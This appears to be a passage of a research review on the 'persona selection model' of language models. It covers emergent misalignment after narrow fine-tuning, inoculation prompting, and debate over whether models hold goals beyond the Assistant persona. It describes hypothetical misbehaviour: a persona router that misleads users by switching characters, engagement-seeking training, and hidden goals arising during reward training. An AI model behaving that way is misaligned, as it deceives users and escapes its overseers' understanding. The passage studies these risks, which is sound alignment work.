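*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for shared directions. A model's activations on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, and training shifted the activations on training and test questions in overlapping ways. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that the spread of misalignment also depends on the fine-tuning method, whereas an ideal reader would draw the same conclusion about a speaker from the same examples whichever parameters developers adjusted.

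Another explanation for the effect of context, from Tan and colleagues, is that the added instruction makes the training examples less surprising. If q is the probability that a model gives to the correct token, the upward push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − q. An instruction that raises q from 0.05 to 0.90 cuts 1 − q from 0.95 to 0.10, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), instructions that brought out a bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, which fits this explanation.

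The method also works when motives aren't at issue. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. Reckless medical advice and reckless financial advice may share a direction because, in human writing, the same people tend to give both. Author inference in pretraining could have built the direction, and later training could push the model along it. Another of Tan's experiments supports the idea that knowledge about characters matters. The researchers taught a model that Alice answers in capitals and Bob in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations suppressed a habit only after this training.

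There is good evidence that models represent personas, but much weaker evidence that training updates these representations as a careful reader would. A direction in a model's activations that changes many kinds of advice at once does not necessarily represent the beliefs or plans of anyone who might give that advice.

### Whether anything besides the Assistant has goals

Marks and colleagues disagree about this and describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, training might add a simple router that selects which persona speaks.

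A router that selects personas could steer a model toward a result that no persona wants. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads the user even though neither character lies. Training for user engagement could similarly produce a router that keeps choosing whichever persona holds the user's attention.

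Outside the usual dialogue format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, because an agent with its own aims would presumably pursue them outside dialogue too.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between an easy probability problem and a request for a plan to poison a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result of the flip and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model gave a probability of 88 per cent to the outcome that led to the easy problem and 1 per cent to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while its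 base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

This is a very bad prediction of a fair coin. Counting only the two outcomes, the model's expected loss would be about 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gave them equal probability. Post-training has therefore made the model worse at predicting this user by shifting its predictions toward the Assistant's preferences. Each view can explain this shift differently.

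| View | What might have goals besides the Assistant | Explanation of the coin test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoggoth | The model itself | The model has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |
| Narrative | The story around the Assistant, in a loose sense | The model expects events to go as the Assistant would like |
| Operating system | Nothing | The Assistant's traits leak into other people's words |

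This is the closest thing in these experiments to a steering goal, meaning one that stays the same whoever the model is predicting. But a bias towards one word doesn't show that the model compared the consequences of both outcomes and chose between them.

### How much reward training changes

Networks trained only by reward can learn to play chess and Go extremely well without seeing any human games. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without a persona, and an assistant that gets enough reward training might acquire goals that no writer in its data had. This partly supports the later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay, who complained that the question about prediction no longer had practical importance. Byrnes expects later systems to depart from imitation in a similar way.

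Marks and colleagues give two reasons personas might survive post-training. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, a model that can already simulate many people with goals can fit the new training most easily by adapting one of them, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. They cite conflicting evidence on the first reason. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

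They also say that the persona selection model didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they didn't measure this. Anthropic's shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, lists as open questions whether post-training creates goals outside the persona and whether the theory will hold for future systems.

A critic can accept the theory for current assistants and still doubt that it will hold for more capable ones. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that the training text contains no real superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave. Reward training on maths and programming is also unlike the way people grow up, and might change the character in ways no person would change. One reader replied that the motives strengthened earlier in training would probably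 persist as the model became more capable. Studies of today's personas can't settle which view is right.

Few studies have measured how reward training affects personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers typically makes models worse at expressing the personas they are asked to play. The decline was smaller when each training problem came with a randomly chosen persona. Binz's group similarly found that post-trained models are worse than their base versions at predicting people's choices. Both results suggest that post-training narrows the range of people a model can imitate.

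If a model can play fewer characters after post-training, role-playing tests don't show what has replaced that range. A model that plays a pirate badly may have a firmer Assistant persona, or may rely less on personas altogether, and its score would be the same in both cases. Studies that compare features before and after post-training find few new ones, under 1 per cent in one comparison, but a few features could still matter a great deal.

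Most of the interventions described here also followed only brief extra training. Wang and colleagues warn that their method relies on the model's representations changing little, and that longer training might require other tools. A feature dictionary built from pretraining text works well for finding characters such as villains and jokers, but researchers using it could easily miss a goal that first appeared during months of reward training.
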